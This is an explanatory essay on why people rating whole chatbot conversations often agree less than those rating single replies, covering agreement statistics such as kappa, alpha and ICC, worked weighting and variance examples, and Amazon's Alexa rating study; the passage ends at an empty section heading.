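# Why rating whole conversations can produce more disagreement than rating single responses

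## What raters are asked to judge and how their agreement is measured

Developers of conversational AI systems, such as chatbots and voice assistants, rely on people, usually called raters or annotators, to judge how well the systems do. Raters can score a system's replies one at a time or give one verdict on a complete conversation. Raters who judge complete conversations often agree with one another less than raters who judge replies, because they weight turns differently, read the user's aim differently, blame different turns for a failure and have more to read. The gap is large in some studies and small in others, and in a few it vanishes or reverses. The studies vary a lot in what raters judged and which statistic the researchers used to measure agreement, so interpreting the results requires attention to both.

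### Four units of judgement

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a vegetarian main course for six, and the chatbot gives a good recipe for mushroom lasagne. The user then mentions that one guest cannot eat dairy, and the chatbot offers a "dairy-free" version that still contains ricotta. When the user points this out, the chatbot apologises and gives a recipe for lentil curry without dairy. The conversation has three turns, each made up of a user message and the chatbot's reply.

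A *single-response rating* is a judgement of one reply, such as giving the ricotta recipe 1 out of 5. The score can depend on how much of the earlier conversation the rater sees. A rater who hasn't seen the message about the guest has no reason to count the ricotta as a fault.

A rater giving *per-turn ratings* scores each reply separately, for example 5, 1 and 4. A rater giving a *running rating* scores the conversation so far at each turn, which might produce 5, then 2, then 3. The final 3 is lower than the 4 for the curry alone because the ricotta still counts against the chatbot. A *whole-conversation rating* is a single score given at the end, perhaps also a 3. It covers the same text as the last running rating, but a rater giving running ratings has already committed to two earlier scores.

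Who does the rating also matters. The person who wanted dinner, a participant rater, knows whether giving up the lasagne was a disappointment, while an outside rater reads only the transcript and has to guess.

### Why developers collect ratings

Developers use people's ratings to train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they collect people's preferences between outputs, fit a *reward model* that predicts which output people would prefer, and adjust the chatbot so that its outputs score well on that model. Ratings are also used to compare chatbots. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes how visitors to the public website Chatbot Arena write a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". Visitors may continue the conversation before voting, so the votes behind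 the Arena's leaderboard mix judgements of single replies with judgements of longer exchanges.

Both uses commonly rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for turning pairwise votes into scores. Each competitor *i* has a score θᵢ, and the probability that *i* beats *j* is 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)). Equal scores give each competitor an even chance of winning, and a one-point lead gives the leader about a 73% chance. If raters split evenly between two answers, the model fits equal scores, whether the raters found the answers equally good or half strongly preferred one and half strongly preferred the other.

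That loss of information can hurt training. In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), reward models trained on a mixture of pairs with opposite preferences tended to pick up spurious cues such as text format. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that a reward model trained on pooled preferences cannot distinguish unanimous cases from evenly split ones. This is right when developers collect one vote per pair or reduce the votes to a majority label before training, but it seems too strong when several people vote on each pair, since a unanimous vote would produce a large gap between the pair's fitted scores.

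One weakness of majority labels is that they depend on which annotators are included. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) simulated small pools of annotators judging harmfulness. The majority label differed from the verdict of all annotators on 17 prompts when only the more consistent annotators were used, and on 11 when only the less consistent ones were used.

Leading models are hard to rank because their scores are close. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that removing 0.003% of the votes, or one or two in fifty thousand, could change the top-ranked model on Chatbot Arena. They searched for the votes whose removal would change the rankings most, so the result doesn't predict the effect of ordinary disagreement, but it shows how small the lead can be. Rankings from MT-bench, another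 comparison of chatbots, were harder to change, which Huang and colleagues think is probably because it uses expert annotators and carefully built prompts.

### Percent agreement and kappa

Inter-rater agreement is how consistently different raters judge the same item. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which the raters' labels match. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement statistics, warns that percent agreement can overstate reliability because some matches happen by chance. It also depends on how many raters have to match. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each conversation turn, and all five agreed on about 25% of items. This figure is less poor than it sounds, because five people flipping coins would all match only one time in sixteen, whereas two people would match half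 the time.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is the share of matches that would turn up if each rater kept using each label as often as before but handed the labels out at random. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would give, and a negative value is worse than chance. Suppose two raters mark 20 conversations as good or bad:

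| | Rater B: good | Rater B: bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: good | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Rater A: bad | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Total | 11 | 9 | 20 |

Raters A and B both say "good" on 9 of the 20 conversations and both say "bad" on 6, so their observed agreement is 15/20, or 0.75. Rater A says "good" 60% of the time and rater B 55%. By chance, they would both say "good" on 0.60 × 0.55 = 0.33 of the conversations and both say "bad" on 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.18. Expected agreement is therefore 0.33 + 0.18 = 0.51, and kappa is (0.75 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or about 0.49.

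Plain kappa measures agreement between two raters and counts every disagreement equally. Fleiss' kappa allows more than two raters, and weighted kappa gives partial credit when two ratings are close on an ordered scale.

### Alpha, ICC and correlation

Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreement instead, as 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It can be used with any number of raters and with missing ratings. The researcher chooses how to measure the distance between ratings, so a disagreement between 4 and 5 can count less than one between 1 and 5. As with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

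The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between the items rated. Of its several versions, ICC(2,1) measures absolute agreement for a single rater's score, so it falls when one rater is stricter than another. ICC(3,1) measures only consistency, so a constant offset between raters doesn't affect it. When the second number is *k* instead of 1, the ICC applies to the average of *k* raters' scores, which is normally more reliable than one rater's score.

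Spearman's and Kendall's rank correlations measure whether two raters put the items in the same order, whatever scores they used. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. James treats all of these as measures of association, which is weaker than agreement.

The choice among these statistics can matter more than anything the raters did. Imagine that one rater gives three conversations 2, 3 and 4, and a more generous rater gives the same three 3, 4 and 5. Here is what each statistic makes of those six numbers:

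| Statistic | Value |
|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.29 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared distances | 0.55 |
| ICC(2,1), absolute agreement | 0.67 |
| ICC(3,1), consistency | 1.00 |
| Spearman, Kendall or Pearson correlation | 1.00 |

### Near-zero kappa when almost every score matches

The raters could also match on 15 of the 20 conversations by both calling all 15 good. If rater A then says "good" 90% of the time and rater B 85%, expected agreement rises to 0.78 and kappa falls from 0.49 to −0.14, even though the raters match just as often.

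*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) shows the same thing with real data from veterinary medicine. Two examiners checked the left eyes of 60 dogs and recommended for or against breeding. They agreed on 53 dogs (88%), but 52 of those agreements were "yes", and kappa was 0.18. When the researchers rearranged the data so that the 53 agreements were split almost evenly between "yes" and "no", kappa rose to 0.77. This is called the "kappa paradox", a name that goes back to Feinstein and Cicchetti in 1990.

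A clinical study from March 2026, *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (Tan, Dai and colleagues), is an extreme case. It used a language model to write conversations between a patient and a clinician, each built around one recommendation from a medical guideline. Clinicians checked a sample of 1,500, scoring each conversation 0, 0.5 or 1 on three questions. Two groups of clinicians gave identical scores 97.05% of the time on whether the conversation contained the recommendation, but kappa was −0.01. Nearly every conversation received a 1, and these two figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 97.1% agreement.

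The other two questions had very different kappas but may have had nearly the same raw agreement. On whether the conversation, up to the point just before the recommendation, set up a sensible context for it, the clinicians matched on 86.6% of scores, with a kappa of 0.29. On whether the conversation was free of clinically unreasonable content, kappa was 0.72, and the scores were more spread out, with about 55% at 0.5 and 44% at 1. If both groups used the scores in roughly those proportions, a kappa of 0.72 implies identical scores about 86% of the time.

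Tan and colleagues attribute the low values mainly to the imbalance in the scores. Imbalance does lower kappa, but the low values are still meaningful. A kappa of about zero means that the few conversations one group marked down were mostly not the ones the other group marked down. The dog example shows the same problem, with the examiners' agreement, calculated separately for each answer, at 94% for "yes" and 22% for "no". The 97% agreement therefore offers some reassurance that a batch of conversations is broadly sound, but the low kappa is a reason to doubt that raters can pick out the faulty ones.

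### The same order at different score levels

Raters can also agree on which conversations are better but disagree on what scores to give them. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (September 2026), Li, Mo and colleagues compared an AI system with practising audiologists on 58 simulated hearing cases. For each case, the AI and a human each held one consultation of up to 30 turns. Four audiologists acted as raters, without knowing which consultations were the AI's. Two of them rated each consultation, scoring it as a whole on a list of 21 items.

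The overall score had an ICC(2,1) of 0.57, which Li and colleagues call moderate, but the Pearson correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.70 to 0.92. One rater gave the AI consultations an average of 4.81 out of 5 and the human ones 3.62, while another gave them 3.74 and 2.37. A score of about 3.7 was typical of an AI consultation for the second rater and close to typical of a human one for the first. The raters saw different, overlapping sets of cases, so differences between the cases may explain some of that gap, but all four raters scored the AI higher on average. Where the same rater scored both consultations for a case, the AI scored higher in 107 of 115 comparisons.

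That level of agreement is good enough for deciding whether the AI did better than the humans, but not for a rule such as "review every consultation that scores below 4", because the list of consultations to review would depend on who did the scoring. Averaging two raters' scores raised the ICC to 0.73. The ICC also has a problem similar to kappa's. Pairs of raters matched between 83% and 100% of the time on whether the follow-up plan was appropriate, but the ICC was only 0.33 because nearly every consultation passed, which left little variance to explain.

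How harshly a rater judges can also change over time. Chen and colleagues tracked Chatbot Arena votes on pairs of models that had not changed, and the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share also rose within individual voters' votes. The stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat in 2024.

### Comparing agreement across studies

Three papers from 2026 show why published agreement figures are hard to compare. In *ConvoDrift* (2026), three annotators rated whole conversations on five-point scales, reaching an alpha of 0.964 on the coherence of the turns and 0.763 on the accuracy of labels for changes in tone. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), two annotators judged whether whole conversations had completed the user's task. They agreed on 62%, with a kappa of 0.25, and disagreed mostly about conversations with no concrete task, such as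 a user saying "Hi". In *Useless but Safe?* (2026), annotators judged whether individual user messages, which the paper counts as turns, sounded natural. A majority found 82.1% of the 421 messages natural, but kappa was 0.057, and the share that individual annotators accepted ranged from 11.9% to 100%.

These figures don't show whether people agree more about whole conversations or single messages. Agreement is highest for whole conversations and lowest for single messages, but the questions, scales, raters, statistics and spread of scores all differ, and any one of these differences could produce gaps of this size.

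The best evidence on whole-conversation rating comes from studies that change only the unit being rated and keep the conversations, raters, scale and statistic the same. Even in these studies, if most replies are fine but most conversations contain a bad one, the two sets of scores will be distributed differently, which can change kappa even when raters agree just as often. Readers can check for this effect if a study reports percent agreement and the distribution of scores alongside kappa.

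## A constructed example: raters who agree on every turn and differ on the conversation

Two raters can give every reply in a conversation the same score and still disagree about the conversation. Suppose both raters score the five turns of an invented conversation 5, 5, 4, 2 and 1 out of 5. An instruction to rate the whole conversation from 1 to 5 doesn't specify how to combine those scores.

A rater who counts every turn equally arrives at the average, 3.4. Another rater might form an opinion early and hardly revise it, which amounts to turn weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05:

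0.4 × 5 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.05 × 1 = 4.35

A rater who cares mostly about how the conversation ended might use the same weights in reverse, which gives 2.35. And a rater who thinks a conversation is only as good as its worst turn gives it a 1. Here are the four rules applied to this conversation and to two others:

| Rule | 5, 5, 4, 2, 1 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 5, 2, 3, 2, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
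| Equal weights | 3.4 | 4 | 3.4 |
| Early turns count most | 4.35 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Late turns count most | 2.35 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Worst turn | 1 | 4 | 2 |

A conversation that earns a 4 at every turn gets a 4 overall under every rule, so weighting matters only when quality is uneven. Even then it may not matter much. The third conversation has the same average as the first, but its good and bad turns are arranged symmetrically, so the early-weighting and late-weighting raters agree. They disagree most when a conversation steadily gets worse or better.

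Researchers can check whether raters disagree about a conversation because they weight its turns differently. If so, their overall verdicts should vary more when the turn scores are uneven than when they are similar.

### Averages and worst turns in practice

Designers of automated tests also use different rules for combining turn scores. *UniDial-EvalKit* (2026), which describes a toolkit for testing language models on multi-turn conversations, notes that some benchmarks average the scores and others take the minimum. On Multi-IF, a test of how well models follow instructions over several turns, Qwen3-Max scored 81.73% with averaging and 68.61% when only the worst turn of each conversation counted. GLM-5 fell from 52.63% to 25.88%. The ranking of the models stayed fairly stable, so the choice of rule matters more for claims about a model's score than for claims about which model is better.

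Some evidence suggests that people give extra weight to the worst turn when they rate a conversation. For *MT-Bench-101* (2024), five experts rated 100 whole conversations from 1 to 10, and GPT-4 scored the same conversations turn by turn. Using GPT-4's lowest turn score as the rating for the whole conversation gave 87% agreement with the experts, while using its average gave 75%. The experts agreed with one another 80% of the time. However, they were judging whether the replies met the requirements of a set task, and the turns depended closely on one another, so one failure probably lowered the rating more than it would in small talk.

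*Soda-Eval* (2024) also prefers the minimum for open-ended chat, on the grounds that a conversation containing a critical error can't be good. Under that rule, though, most of its conversations scored 2. This makes conversations harder to tell apart, and it can lower kappa and the ICC even when raters often give the same score.

### Splitting a disagreement into scores and weights

Real raters usually differ in their turn scores as well as their weights. If each verdict is a weighted average, the gap between two raters' verdicts splits exactly into two parts, each summed over the turns:

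gap = Σ (average weight × difference in turn scores) + Σ (difference in weights × average turn score)

The sociologist and demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published this kind of split in 1955 (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025, *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*). She meant it for questions such as why two populations have different death rates. Part of the difference may come from different death rates at the same age, and part from one population being older. In a conversation, the turns correspond to the age groups, the turn scores to the death rates, and the weights to each age group's share of the population.

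Suppose rater A scores the declining conversation as before and favours its early turns, while rater B favours the late turns but is kinder about them:

| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A's scores | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4.35 |
| Rater A's weights | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.05 | |
| Rater B's scores | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3.45 |
| Rater B's weights | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.4 | |

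Rater A's verdict is 0.90 higher. The scores differ only on turns 4 and 5, where the average weights are 0.2 and 0.225, so the score differences contribute 0.2 × (−1) + 0.225 × (−2) = −0.65. The weight differences contribute 0.35 × 5 + 0.2 × 5 − 0.2 × 2.5 − 0.35 × 2 = 1.55. The two parts add up to 0.90.

In this case, the differences in scores and weights partly cancel. If rater B had given the last two turns the same scores as rater A, their verdicts would have been 2.00 apart instead of 0.90. With slightly different numbers, the verdicts could have matched exactly. A study that collected only whole-conversation ratings would then have recorded perfect agreement, even though the raters scored two of the five turns differently and weighted four differently.

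This split is exact, but others are too. If we multiply the score differences by rater A's weights instead of the average weights, the scores' contribution is −0.20, and if we use rater B's weights, it is −1.10. The weights' contribution also changes, so the total stays the same. Kitagawa's average weights give a result halfway between the two. This is a reasonable convention, but claims like "most of this disagreement is about weighting" can depend on that choice.

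A bigger practical problem is that nobody can observe the weights. Many sets of weights fit a rater's five turn scores and one verdict, so researchers have to estimate them from many conversations. Facebook AI's comparison of five rating methods gives some evidence on which turns count. The worst-turn rule also complicates this estimation because it puts all the weight on whichever turn scored lowest, so the weights change from one conversation to the next.

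### Where intent, blame and length enter

Disagreements about what the user wanted mostly affect the turn scores. In the conversation about a vegetarian dinner, a rater who thinks the user specifically wanted lasagne may mark down the lentil curry, while a rater who thinks any dairy-free main course would do may give it a 5. These disagreements can also affect the weights, because if the user only wanted a usable recipe by the end, the last turn deserves nearly all the weight.

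Raters who disagree about credit assignment, meaning which turns to blame for a failure, can agree more about the whole conversation than about its turns. Suppose a chatbot fails to ask an important question in turn 2 and gives a useless answer in turn 4 as a result. One rater blames turn 2 and scores the five turns 5, 2, 5, 5, 5. The other blames turn 4 and scores them 5, 5, 5, 2, 5. They disagree on two turns out of five, but if they weight the turns equally, both give the conversation 4.4.

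This works only if the blame moves between turns with equal weight. If both raters use the early-heavy weights, their verdicts are 4.1 and 4.7, even though they agree on how bad the failure was. Blame can also change the weights, for example when a rater decides that turn 4 was bound to fail and mostly ignores it.

Length affects both how raters score turns and how they weight them. A rater with a lot to read may skim, which gives some turns little or no weight, or may score turns from a vague memory. A longer conversation also has more turns for raters to weight differently. But chance errors also have more opportunity to cancel out, which can make raters agree more about a long conversation than about any single reply in it.

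### Separating the sources of variance

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in 1963, is a way to work out how much of the variation in a set of ratings comes from each of its sources, which include the things rated, the raters and the other conditions of measurement. *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1992) illustrates it with a hypothetical investigator who measures people's writing ability by having raters score several essays from each person. A conversation is like a person in that example, with its turns as the essays.

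For whole-conversation ratings, four quantities are needed:

- *a* is the true variance between conversations, or how much they differ in average quality.
- *b* is the true variance within conversations, or how much turns differ from their own conversation's average.
- *c* is the variance from rater error that persists through a conversation, such as a misreading of what the user wanted.
- *d* is the variance from rater error that changes from turn to turn, such as a missed mistake.

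"True" here means what would be left after averaging over a very large number of raters. A rater's general strictness counts towards *c* only if the ICC measures absolute agreement.

Suppose each verdict is the plain average of *T* turns, and the turn-level parts of the scores vary independently. Averaging *T* independent quantities divides their variance by *T*, so *b* and *d* shrink. *a* and *c* don't, because they are the same at every turn. The ICC for one rater's verdict is therefore

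ICC = (a + b/T) / (a + b/T + c + d/T)

Setting *T* to 1 gives the ICC for a single turn.

Brennan's invented figures for the corresponding quantities are 0.25, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.12. With one rater, the formula gives an ICC of 0.71 for one essay and 0.84 for the average of ten. More material helps, but less than the Spearman–Brown formula, a standard rule for test length, predicts. In Brennan's example with two raters, where the investigator wants to generalise to other essay prompts, going from three prompts to six raises reliability from 0.74 to 0.82, compared with the 0.85 that Spearman–Brown predicts. The prediction is too high because it assumes all error shrinks with more essays, while a rater's persistent misjudgement of a person does not.

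Generalising to other prompts also changes what counts as error. Brennan gets a reliability of 0.74 by counting variation between a person's essays as error, since different prompts would have given a different result. If the investigator cares only about these three prompts, the same variation counts as true variance and reliability is 0.88. The second case applies to raters judging a particular transcript, which is why *b* appears as true variance in the formula above. A developer using the transcripts to estimate how good a chatbot is in general would have to count some of *b* as error.

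### When the whole is harder to agree on than one turn

The ICC rises and falls with the ratio of true variance to error variance. For one turn this ratio is (a + b) / (c + d). For the whole conversation, after multiplying top and bottom by *T*, it is (Ta + b) / (Tc + d). Raters therefore agree less about the whole when

(Ta + b)(c + d) < (a + b)(Tc + d)

Multiplying out and cancelling the terms that appear on both sides leaves (T − 1)ad < (T − 1)bc. For any conversation of more than one turn, and with both kinds of error present, this means

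a/c < b/d

So agreement falls exactly when the ratio of true variance to error is lower for the parts of the scores that persist through a conversation than for the parts that change by turn. This condition doesn't depend on *T*, so a longer conversation makes the effect bigger but doesn't change its direction.

The following two cases have the same ICC for single turns and go opposite ways at ten turns:

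| | a | b | c | d | ICC, one turn | ICC, ten turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement falls | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Agreement rises | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.79 |

In the first case, *a/c* is 0.5 and *b/d* is 2. Most conversations mix good and bad replies and are about equally good overall. Raters can tell a good reply from a bad one, but each also forms an overall impression of the conversation, perhaps because they read the user's aim differently, and this raises or lowers all their scores for it. Averaging the scores removes most of the differences between replies, which raters could agree on, but keeps the effect of each rater's impression.

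In the second case, *a/c* is 6 and *b/d* is about 0.57. Some conversations are good nearly all the way through, and others are just as consistently poor. Raters make plenty of mistakes about individual replies, or blame different replies for the same failure, but they have little lasting bias about the conversation. Their mistakes average out, leaving mostly real differences between conversations.

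The ICC can fall even when raters' scores move closer together. In the first case, error variance drops from 0.8 for one turn to 0.44 for ten, so two raters' scores are typically closer for the whole conversation. The ICC falls because true variance drops much further, from 1.0 to 0.28. Whether this counts as "more disagreement" depends on how the ratings are used. The lower ICC is a problem for someone trying to pick out the better conversations, but less of a problem for someone who only needs two raters' scores to be within a point of each other.

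### Adding unequal weights

So far the formula has assumed equal weights, which leaves out the disagreement in the opening example. Suppose instead that one rater uses the early-heavy weights *w* on five-turn conversations and another uses the same weights reversed, *v*. If turn quality has no general tendency to rise or fall, their agreement becomes

(a + b Σwv) / (a + c + (b + d) Σw²)

where Σwv, the overlap between the two sets of weights, is 0.1225, and Σw² is 0.285. With equal weights, five turns would give ICCs of 0.43 in the first case and 0.74 in the second. Opposite weights lower these to 0.32 and 0.64.

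The second figure is still above the 0.56 for a single turn. Even a sharp disagreement about which turns matter need not cancel the benefit of averaging if conversations differ enough in overall quality. The loss would be larger if many conversations steadily declined or recovered, because raters who weight early turns would then consistently reach different verdicts from raters who weight late ones.

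### How large persistent rater error can be

Adding raters reduces persistent error, but showing each rater more material doesn't. *Examining rater and occasion influences in observational assessments*, a study of ratings of learners in clinical settings, uses a reliability formula that divides the rater variance by the number of raters and the occasion variance by the total number of ratings. More ratings from the same rater therefore shrink only the occasion term, while more raters shrink both. If conversation raters' errors are mostly persistent, hiring more raters will reduce error much more than showing each rater more turns.

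Among AI raters, persistent error can be large. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (Lin, 2026) combined 11 open models with different prompts and scoring methods to make 880 raters, which scored 189 interviews for symptoms of depression. The choice of model explained 30.0% of the variance in total scores, while stable differences between participants explained 10.5%. Adding up eight symptom ratings didn't remove the model's influence. The raters' answers were highly consistent across the eight symptoms, but those with more consistent answers were no more accurate. Lin notes that a model can apply one overall impression to every symptom, whether that impression is right or wrong.

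Some of this error is easy to fix. Pairs of reasonably accurate AI raters disagreed 40% of the time on whether a participant screened positive, mostly because some raters were much more lenient than others. Resetting each rater's threshold using 40 participants with known questionnaire scores cut the disagreement to 20%. The rest was disagreement about *which* people to flag, and moving the threshold couldn't remove it. With human raters, too, it would be worth separating general strictness from disagreement about particular conversations before deciding that they need more training or a new rubric.

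Data from whole conversations alone can't show how far these results carry over. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) had 117 crowdworkers rate 200 film-recommendation conversations on 18 qualities, with about five raters per conversation. The reliability of a single rating ranged from 0.12 for how human the recommender seemed to 0.30 for accuracy and satisfaction. Averaging across raters raised these to 0.41 and 0.69.

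Müller and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to some raters being consistently stricter than others, but their figures don't establish this. As evidence, they cite a simpler model, without a separate term for strictness, that gave a reliability of zero for 17 of the 18 qualities. But for a single rating, both models divide the variance between conversations by the total variance, so they should give similar reliabilities whether or not strictness is the cause. The zeros look more like a problem with fitting the simpler model.

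They also found that answers to many of the 18 questions moved together, which they interpret as a halo effect, in which one general impression affects the other answers. If such an impression also affects how a rater judges every turn, it is part of *c*. But a whole-conversation rating combines *c* with *d/T* and *a* with *b/T*, so researchers can separate them only if the same raters also score the individual turns.

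## Amazon's Alexa study: judging a reply against judging the conversation so far

In *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation*, Amazon researchers Bodigutla, Polymenakos and Matsoukas (2019) compared two ways of rating conversations with Alexa, the company's voice assistant. Annotators who rated each reply ranked the turns in nearly the same order, while annotators who rated the conversation so far hardly agreed. The second method followed an older scheme called Interaction Quality, which had worked much better on phone calls to a bus information line.

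### Interaction Quality and the bus line

Schmitt, Schatz and Minker (2011), in *Modeling and Predicting Quality in Spoken Human-Computer Interaction*, devised Interaction Quality, a score given at every step of a call to an automated phone service. PARADISE, the best-known method at the time, predicted how satisfied users would be with a whole call. That was enough to compare two systems, but it couldn't show that a call was going wrong in time to fix it. With Interaction Quality, a system could change its approach or pass the caller to a human operator, and designers could see which prompts needed work.

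Callers themselves were a poor source of these scores. They would have to press a button or speak a rating after every step, as Ultes, Schmitt and Minker (2013) point out in *On Quality Ratings for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, and most callers just want their information quickly. Schmitt and colleagues therefore used outside raters, who tried to take the caller's point of view. An earlier attempt at this by another group had gone badly, with rank correlations between raters of 0.04 to 0.32, so Schmitt and colleagues wrote a set of rules:

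- Every call starts at 5, and the score normally moves by no more than one point at a time.
- Raters keep the history of the call in mind, so a call that has gone badly for a long time recovers slowly.
- If the caller starts an unrelated query, raters judge it independently of what came before, although its first score must equal the last score of the previous query.

Three advanced students of computer science and engineering rated 200 calls to Pittsburgh's bus line. The calls contained 4,885 exchanges, each a system prompt followed by the caller's response, which is the reverse of the order in a turn. The rank correlation between raters was 0.72, but kappa was only 0.31, and all three raters gave different scores on 21% of exchanges. Some of the disagreement came from differences in strictness, since one rater gave the lowest score to 443 exchanges and another gave it to 1,072.

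The rules probably raised the correlation too. All three raters start every call at 5, and scores tend to fall as problems accumulate, so even raters who agree on little else will tend to score early exchanges above late ones.

Ultes and colleagues then compared expert ratings with callers' own. In a laboratory study, 38 people made 128 calls to the bus system and rated each conversation as it progressed. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the experts' ratings and a weighted kappa of 0.5. Ultes and colleagues considered this close enough to recommend using experts instead of users.

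### Eight users and 30 goals

Alexa's users often do several things in one session. In an example from Bodigutla and colleagues, a user asks for music, interrupts it to cancel an appointment, and then makes the cancellation depend on whether it is raining. They thought that keeping track of the quality of such a session was too mentally demanding for annotators. Their alternative, Response Quality, rates each reply on a scale from 1, if the system fails to understand the request, to 5, if it satisfies the request completely and efficiently.

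To compare the schemes, the researchers gave eight users 30 goals to achieve with Alexa. Six of the services involved treated every request separately, and two could hold a conversation over several turns. For 15 of the goals, the users rated their satisfaction with each reply. For the other 15, they rated the interaction so far at each turn. Six annotators then listened to the recordings, three for each scheme.

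| | Per-turn ratings | Running ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Turns rated | 950 | 700 |
| Correlation between annotators | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Correlation with users' own ratings | 0.76 | 0.32 |

An earlier version of the paper, Bodigutla, Wang and colleagues' *Domain-Independent turn-level Dialogue Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (2019), gives 0.26 and 0.36 for the running ratings, and its per-turn figures match the later version's. Neither version explains why the running figures changed, but the change is small compared with the gap between the two rating schemes.

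The study has fewer running ratings because the researchers left out turns where users were unsure what rating to give. If the two sets of goals took about the same number of turns, users were unsure roughly a quarter of the time, so even the people in the conversation found this judgement hard. Leaving those turns out should, if anything, have made the running scheme look better.

### Where one goal ends and the next begins

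Bodigutla and colleagues suggest that annotators had trouble working out user intent. Because Interaction Quality treats unrelated queries separately, the annotators giving running ratings also had to mark each turn where the user started a new goal. Their agreement on these marks had a kappa of 0.16.

The paper doesn't report percent agreement, and a kappa of 0.16 is compatible with very different levels of it. If two annotators each marked half the turns as new goals, they would have agreed on 58% of turns. If each marked a tenth, they would have agreed on about 85%, but each would have marked only about a quarter of the turns that the other marked as new goals.

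Disagreement about where one goal ends and the next begins can affect running ratings. In an invented session, a user asks a voice assistant about trains to Leeds, tries twice to buy a ticket, and then orders a taxi to the station. Raters A and B agree about every reply, but A thinks the whole session is about getting to Leeds, while B thinks the taxi is a new goal.

| Turn | What the assistant does | Reply score, both raters | Running rating, A | Running rating, B |
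|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives the time of the next train | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | Says it can't book a seat | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | Plays a song instead of buying a ticket | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | Asks where the taxi should pick the user up | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | Books the taxi | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | Tells the driver about a large suitcase | 5 | 3 | 5 |

Rater A gives the taxi little weight because the user still has no ticket at the end. Rater B carries the 3 over to turn 4, as the rules require, and from then on judges only how well the assistant handles the taxi. Their final ratings are two points apart. The rank correlation between their reply scores is 1, while the correlation between their running ratings is about 0.5.

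The user could settle the question, but an outside rater has no way to know which score is right. A user who was happy to buy a ticket at the station would probably agree with rater B, and one who needed a reserved seat would agree with rater A. The boundary matters here only because something went wrong before it. If the assistant had sold the user a ticket in turn 2, both raters could have given 5s throughout.

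### Other explanations for the gap

Bodigutla and colleagues show that annotators disagreed about the goals and about the running ratings, but the link between the two is an inference. They don't report the obvious test, which would be to check whether the running ratings differed most in sessions where the annotators disagreed about the goals.

The annotators rating replies could see the full conversation, so their higher agreement probably didn't come from seeing less of it. They were also told to use the user's next message as evidence. This may have helped them agree, since a user who repeats a request gives every annotator the same hint that the last reply failed.

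The two schemes also had different annotators, and experience matters. When three novices rated 400 turns with the per-turn scheme, their correlation was 0.75 instead of 0.94. That is still far above the 0.20 for running ratings, so inexperience alone probably doesn't explain that result.

The 0.94 may also overstate agreement, because a rank correlation ignores differences in how strictly raters score and isn't corrected for chance. But the 0.20 is also a rank correlation, so the choice of statistic doesn't explain the gap.

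A more serious possibility is that the running ratings didn't vary much. A reply score can drop from 5 to 1 in a single turn, while a running rating that starts at 5 and moves one point at a time needs four bad turns to reach 1. If most Alexa sessions were short and went fairly well, most running ratings would have been 4 or 5, and small differences of opinion would have had a large effect on the correlation. The bus calls averaged about 24 exchanges, which left much more room for scores to fall. The paper doesn't include the distribution of the running ratings, which would help settle this.

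Finally, Bodigutla and colleagues proposed the scheme that did better, and they tested the other scheme on a kind of conversation it wasn't designed for. The two schemes also covered different goals. A fairer test would have had the same annotators use both schemes on the same sessions, in varying order.

Even so, the running ratings did much worse on Alexa than on the bus line:

| | Bus line | Alexa |
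|---|---|---|
| Correlation between raters | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| Correlation with users' running ratings | 0.66 | 0.32 |

Annotators can therefore reach some agreement when judging a conversation so far, but something about the Alexa sessions, or how the annotators applied the scheme to them, made it much harder. One plausible reason is that Alexa users had mixed goals, whereas nearly everyone who calls a bus line wants bus information. Another is that the Alexa sessions were short. The published figures aren't enough to separate the two.

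### From running ratings to final verdicts

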